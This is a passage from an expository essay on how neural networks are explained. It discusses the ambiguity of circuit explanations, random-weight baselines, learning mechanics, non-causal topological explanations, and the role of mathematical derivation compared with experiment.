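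Uniqueness might not matter if rival explanations of a network made the same predictions about every possible experiment, because researchers could then use whichever was convenient. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which, as Méloux and colleagues mention, describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The circuits in these studies give the same results only in the experiments used to find them, so someone who relies on the wrong one may later mispredict the network's behaviour.

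### Reporting what the tests leave open

Researchers can acknowledge when their tests don't single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error, then report every explanation consistent with the evidence, along with the uncertainty. For the network with two paths, a researcher who had run only the ordinary faithfulness test would report that A alone, B alone and both together all fit.

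The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. Interpretability researchers can guard against similar mistakes by also running their analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If b of B random copies score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B). If there are 20 copies and all score worse, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

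In one such test, probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words in a review carry much of the information about whether it is positive, and random layers preserve that information. This kind of test rules out explanations that would fit almost any network, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained one.

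Mahale proposes a rule that a regulator could apply. A company would list the reasonable analysis settings in advance, and its statement would be acceptable only if a large enough share of those settings produced it. Even the loosest version requires 80%, but the most common statement about GPT-2 reached only 41%. Meeting the threshold would show that a claim is stable, though it could still be false because every method on the list might miss the same thing.

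Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who make a causal claim should list the assumptions it depends on, test at least one, and explain what would follow if they were false. A claim based on patching, for example, depends on the circuit including every route that matters and on the intervention not switching on a route that is normally inactive. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders often assume that a network has one true set of features. Lin and Liu cite a study in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, which puts that assumption in doubt.

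Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers, including the one on the indirect-object circuit. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Eight supported a causal claim at least partly with a score such as faithfulness, without saying why the score would single out that cause. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person classified them, so the figures don't show how common the practice is. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such sections, but the coders read only abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one.

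Lin and Liu acknowledge that a list of assumptions can turn into boilerplate, but it would still have helped with the two-path network. A researcher who had found only A would have to state the assumption that there was no second path, and readers could then test it.

### Statistical and optimality accounts

Statistical explanations can have the same problem when the training data contains rival causes. The months' circle still appeared after Karkada and colleagues erased the months' co-occurrence counts, because other seasonal words were enough to produce it. This resembles the network with two paths, where removing one sufficient cause changes nothing. To separate the causes, researchers have to alter each one alone and then both together.

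Random networks can help show how much a statistical account has to explain. In Pythia-160m, a linear probe can predict the latitude and longitude of places from the embeddings of their names alone, with an R² of about 0.45. After the embeddings passed through layers with random weights, the R² was still about 0.38, and the trained layers did only somewhat better. Most of the geographic information the probe finds is therefore already in the embeddings, so an account of what the layers compute has to explain only the improvement.

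Optimality accounts are ambiguous mostly in the choice of problem. For a given prior, data and loss, there is normally only one best prediction. But different priors can lead to the same prediction, which is why Aswadi and colleagues also looked at the text a model generates. Cotterell's objection to surprisal theory describes the extreme case, in which the theory fits any behaviour.

When a network has several sufficient causes, the main remedy is to run more interventions. When too many explanations fit the same data, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting which explanations are allowed. Feder and Urbanke did this by fixing the source and the prior before they compared a transformer with the Bayes-optimal predictor. This settles which problem the model solves, but two accounts of why training leads to a particular solution can still make the same prediction. For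 example, margin maximisation and competition between frequencies make the same prediction in modular addition.

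## Whether an explanation needs mathematics as well as experiments

The accounts based on margin maximisation and competition between frequencies consist of theorems supported by experiments, while the account of how Llama-3.1-8B adds months consists of experiments alone. Researchers disagree about whether a purely experimental account is incomplete, and the answer depends partly on what the mathematics is for.

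### Three roles for mathematics

Mathematics can describe a finding, derive it from premises, or prove something about one trained network.

Scaling laws describe a pattern researchers have found in large networks, whose loss falls as a power of the computation used to train them. If the exponent were 0.05, every tenfold increase in computation would multiply the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A company can use such a rule to predict a model's loss before paying to train it. But the rule doesn't explain why the exponent is 0.05 and not 0.1. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that no theory can reliably predict exponents in realistic settings.

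Other findings have a mathematical derivation. For example, when gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step, the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction typically rises and then levels off near 2/η. Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights.

A short calculation shows why that value matters. Suppose the loss for a single weight w is ½hw², where h is the curvature. The slope is hw, so one step changes w to (1 − ηh)w. With η = 0.1 and h = 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, and w approaches the minimum at zero. With h = 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, and it swings back and forth, further each time. The swings grow when h is above 20, which is 2/η. A real network's loss isn't a simple parabola, and later work used the loss's higher-order terms to show that the growing swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which keeps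 the curvature near the threshold.

Proofs about a trained network take its actual weights as premises. The guaranteed accuracies for the largest-number models were proved this way, and they hold for a specific, unsimplified network.

An explanation has a mathematical core if its predictions depend on a derivation or proof. Researchers can test for this by removing the derivation and checking what they can still explain. Without the calculation for a single weight, they could still predict that the curvature will level off near 2/η, because they have measured it many times, but they could not work out what should happen under a different update rule.

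### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of training is emerging from such derivations. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with classical and statistical mechanics. Two of those colleagues, Kunin and Dhruva Karkada, also worked on the derivations for modular addition and the circle of months.

Their argument starts from the fact that nothing about training is hidden. People choose the architecture, the data, the loss and the rule for changing the weights, and they can record every weight and activation. But these ingredients interact in complicated ways. Physicists faced a similar difficulty with gases, and made progress by predicting pressure and temperature instead of the path of every molecule. Learning mechanics would likewise predict aggregate quantities, such as the loss, throughout training. It aims to predict accurately what usually happens, whereas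 a compact proof has to cover the worst case.

They want the theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. To be fundamental, it has to start from how people train networks and eventually derive any assumptions it makes about the trained weights. To be humble, it has to include a description of where it stops working. They expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple theory of the networks that matter in practice. Much of the most complete mathematics so far, including the work on modular addition, concerns small networks on special tasks.

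They cite five lines of evidence that such a theory is possible. The mathematics goes much further in some than in others:

| Line of evidence | Example | How far the mathematics goes |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable cases | Networks without nonlinear functions learn the strongest patterns in the data first | Exact under certain assumptions, but these networks can compute only linear functions |
| Limits | Very wide networks may or may not change their internal features, depending on the scale of their outputs | Exact for infinite width |
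| Empirical laws | Loss falls as a power of computation | No reliable prediction of the exponent |
| Training settings | With the right scaling, the best learning rate for a narrow network also suits a wide one | A derivation for infinite width, which doesn't fully explain the success at practical widths |
| Universal behaviour | Image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise | Partial explanations |

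Proponents of learning mechanics see it as the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as its biology and the study of models' personalities and goals as its psychology. Learning mechanics could help interpretability researchers by explaining how circuits form during training and by working out when common assumptions hold, such as the assumption that features correspond to directions in a network's activations. Interpretability researchers in turn find phenomena for theorists to explain. For example, their discovery of induction heads led theorists to study how such heads arise.

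Simon and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as largely qualitative but consider this natural. Nobody can write down a formula that separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, so people train networks to do it. Deriving how a network recognises dogs would require a mathematical definition of a dog. For behaviour like this, experiments may be the main evidence for a long time.

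### Explanations that are not causal

Some philosophers give mathematics a larger role in explanation. Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, argues that some explanations of physical facts don't work by describing causes. For example, a mother can't share 23 strawberries evenly among her three children without cutting any, because 23 isn't divisible by 3, and this makes her failure more certain than any causal law could.

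An explanation can need mathematics without being of this kind. To explain the strength of the electric field near a long charged wire, physicists use an integral to add up the contributions from every part of the wire. Lange counts this as an ordinary explanation that uses mathematics. The derivation of the months' circle is more like the wire example than the strawberry example, because the way people write about the seasons affects the embeddings through training, and researchers use mathematics to derive the resulting shape.

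Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, object that Lange's account overlooks the direction of explanation. If the mother shared her strawberries evenly, it follows just as certainly that she didn't have 23, but her success doesn't explain how many she had. The flagpole and its shadow raise the same problem. One could also reply to Lange that the strawberry explanation is informative because it shows what the failure depends on, as Woodward asks. The mother would have succeeded with 21 or 24 strawberries.

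In *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, Rabiza (2026) applies non-causal explanation to neural networks. A topological explanation appeals to a pattern of connections, or to a feature of shape that survives stretching, such as a hole. It must also show that the behaviour would have been different if the topology had been different.

A clear example comes from a 2014 demonstration by Chris Olah. One class of numbers lies between −1/3 and 1/3, and the other lies on either side, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A network can't separate the classes if its hidden layer has a single neuron whose response rises steadily. The neuron keeps the numbers in order, so any cutoff leaves some of the outer class on the same side as some of the middle class. We therefore know, without running the network, that no amount of training will help it. Two neurons are enough, since one can mark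 numbers above −1/2 and the other can mark numbers above 1/2.

However, the result depends on the type of neuron. A neuron that squares its input turns the middle class into numbers up to 1/9 and the outer class into numbers from 4/9 to 1, so a single cutoff between them separates the classes.

Rabiza accepts that most published cases are weaker, and calls them candidate explanations because their evidence is mainly correlational. One of the better cases comes from Gabrielsson and Carlsson, who found that the filters in the first layer of image classifiers tend to form a loop of rotated edge detectors. They trained networks on handwritten digits with the first layer set to an ideal loop, set to random filters, or left free to learn. The networks with the ideal loop did best when tested on photographs of house numbers, so adding the loop helps, but nobody tested removing a loop that a network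 had learned. Setting the first layer is also an ordinary intervention, so the experiment gives little reason to regard the explanation as non-causal.

### Explaining without theorems

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) points out that most successful results come from experiments rather than from confirming a theory's predictions, even though neural networks consist entirely of mathematics and code. Real networks have too many parameters, and real data is too messy, to satisfy the assumptions that theorems require.

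Other sciences manage without complete theories. Biologists understand heredity and natural selection even though living things remain hard to predict, and medicine and neuroscience work with partial accounts of the underlying mechanisms. Nguyen thinks deep learning is in a worse position because it is often unclear whether to attribute a behaviour to neurons, layers, training or data. This uncertainty is a reason to want better explanations, but experiments could supply many of them.

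Interventions can also support claims that nobody knows how to derive. Patching showed that Llama does month arithmetic by ordinary addition, although no known theorem about transformers or text implies this. On Woodward's account, this finding already explains the behaviour, because it lets us work out what the model would do if its internal sum were different. With a derivation, we might have been able to predict which other models add this way, but the evidence about Llama is no weaker without one.

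In *Quick Paper Review*, a writer on the forum LessWrong complains that the mathematics of learning mechanics has mostly explained things people already knew and has had few practical uses. Explaining a known result is weaker evidence for a theory, because a theorist who knows the answer can adjust the assumptions until it comes out right. The reviewer's main exception is the method for carrying a learning rate over from small models to large ones, but people could have found that by experiment or with a much simpler model. The reviewer also sees no hope that learning mechanics will reveal the algorithm a particular network has learned.

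In the discussion below the review, the same writer contrasts this work with toy models of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The toy models use much simpler mathematics, but they led to sparse autoencoder variants that at least one leading AI company uses in production.

In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the reviewer partly retracted the criticism after reading more research on infinitely wide networks. Several groups had built on each other's results, and experiments had confirmed some of their predictions. But the reviewer still thought researchers were far from a theory of which features networks learn or why networks do well on new data. The complaint about particular networks also stands. Simon and colleagues aim to predict aggregate quantities, so even a complete learning mechanics might not reveal that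 Llama adds in base ten.

### From the theorem to the trained model

A theorem can be correct and still fail to explain the networks people train. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes a well-known case. Statistical learning theory gives an upper bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The bound depends on the variety of functions the model could learn, and for large networks it was too loose to guarantee anything useful. Researchers hoped to show that the functions networks actually learn are in some sense simple.

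In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers on random labels, and one of them got 95.2% of its training labels right. Random labels have no pattern, so the network must have memorised them. The same kind of network does well on new images when trained on the true labels. Theorems that limit the error on new images based only on the network and the training method were true, but because they left out the data, they had to allow for both outcomes and couldn't explain why the network does well with true labels.

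Theorems about infinite width raise another problem, because researchers can take the limit in more than one way. Suppose a layer has n neurons, and training has to change the network's output by 1. If the output is the sum of the neurons' contributions divided by √n, each neuron has to change by only about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. This change shrinks to zero as n grows, so in the limit the network learns without changing its internal features. If the output is instead the sum divided by n, each neuron has to change by about 1 however wide the network is, so the features change during training. Both limits are equally sound mathematically, but researchers prefer the second for most purposes because experiments show that real networks learn features.

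The second limit led to the method for carrying over learning rates. The theorem describes what happens as the width goes to infinity, but the method is useful only if the best learning rate stabilizes at widths people can train in practice. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't fully explain how well the method works, though later studies have found a few properties of networks that do stabilize quickly.

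Many theorists believe real networks behave like noisy approximations of infinite ones, much as a weather model's grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis, and think little of the mathematical work on large models makes sense without it. Nobody has proved it or stated it precisely. Simon and colleagues say it would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

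In physics, a theorem about an ideal gas concerns an abstraction, and only measurement can connect it with the gas in a bottle. But a simplified network and a real one are both mathematical objects, so someone could in principle prove how much they differ. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues calculated a limit on this difference for networks that combine permutations, which let them extend their argument about an idealised network to many of the real ones.

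Nobody has such a limit for word embeddings and Gemma 2 2B, or for two-layer networks of squaring neurons and the transformer that adds modulo 113. In these cases, the mathematics gives a hypothesis about the real model, and the evidence for it is that measurements match its predictions. That evidence can be strong if the predictions were detailed and could easily have been wrong. But Gemma's circle might arise for a different reason than the one in word embeddings, in which case the derivation would not explain it.

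The best test would be to change the premise and see whether the real model changes as predicted. For example, researchers could retrain Gemma on text in which words for different times of year appear together much less often. If the derivation applies, the ripples in the circle should grow. Without experiments like this, it is too early to say that the theorem explains Gemma's geometry.

### Removing the derivation from each kind of account

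Most mechanistic accounts could still explain what each part of a model does without their mathematics. We would still know which neurons do much of the adding in Llama's layer 18, and that changing the internal sum changes the month the model outputs. Someone who accepts the no-coincidence principle will expect a fuller explanation to exist, but these causal claims don't depend on finding it. A proved bound adds a guarantee, but we can observe that a model attends to the largest number without one.

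A mathematical argument is harder to do without when the claim is that the parts together produce the right answer. In the 25-neuron circuit for combining permutations, a short argument shows that every wrong answer loses points. Without it, we would have a list of neurons and the numbers they use, but no reason to expect the right answer to get the highest score. Experiments could show that it does so on every input, but they would not explain why.

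In a statistical account, the derivation links the premise to the finding. Without it, researchers would know that how often two months co-occur depends on the interval between them, and that the months' embeddings form a circle. They could edit the data to test whether one affects the other, but they could not predict the relative sizes of the ripples, or that historical years should form an open curve. Räz's account depends even more on its mathematics, because a theorem about sufficient statistics connects Salmon's model of explanation with neural networks.

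Explaining a model's behaviour as optimal requires a mathematical derivation, because experiments alone would have to compare that behaviour with every alternative. Without the formula for in-context learning, for example, we would know that some transformers generalise first and memorise later, but not that an ideal learner with a preference for simplicity would do the same. Even the prediction that GPT-4 would favour probable answers came from Bayes' rule.

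Explanations that rely on something being impossible also need a proof. If a thousand training runs failed to separate Olah's two classes with a single neuron, people would suspect that one neuron was not enough, but only the argument about order proves that any further run must fail.
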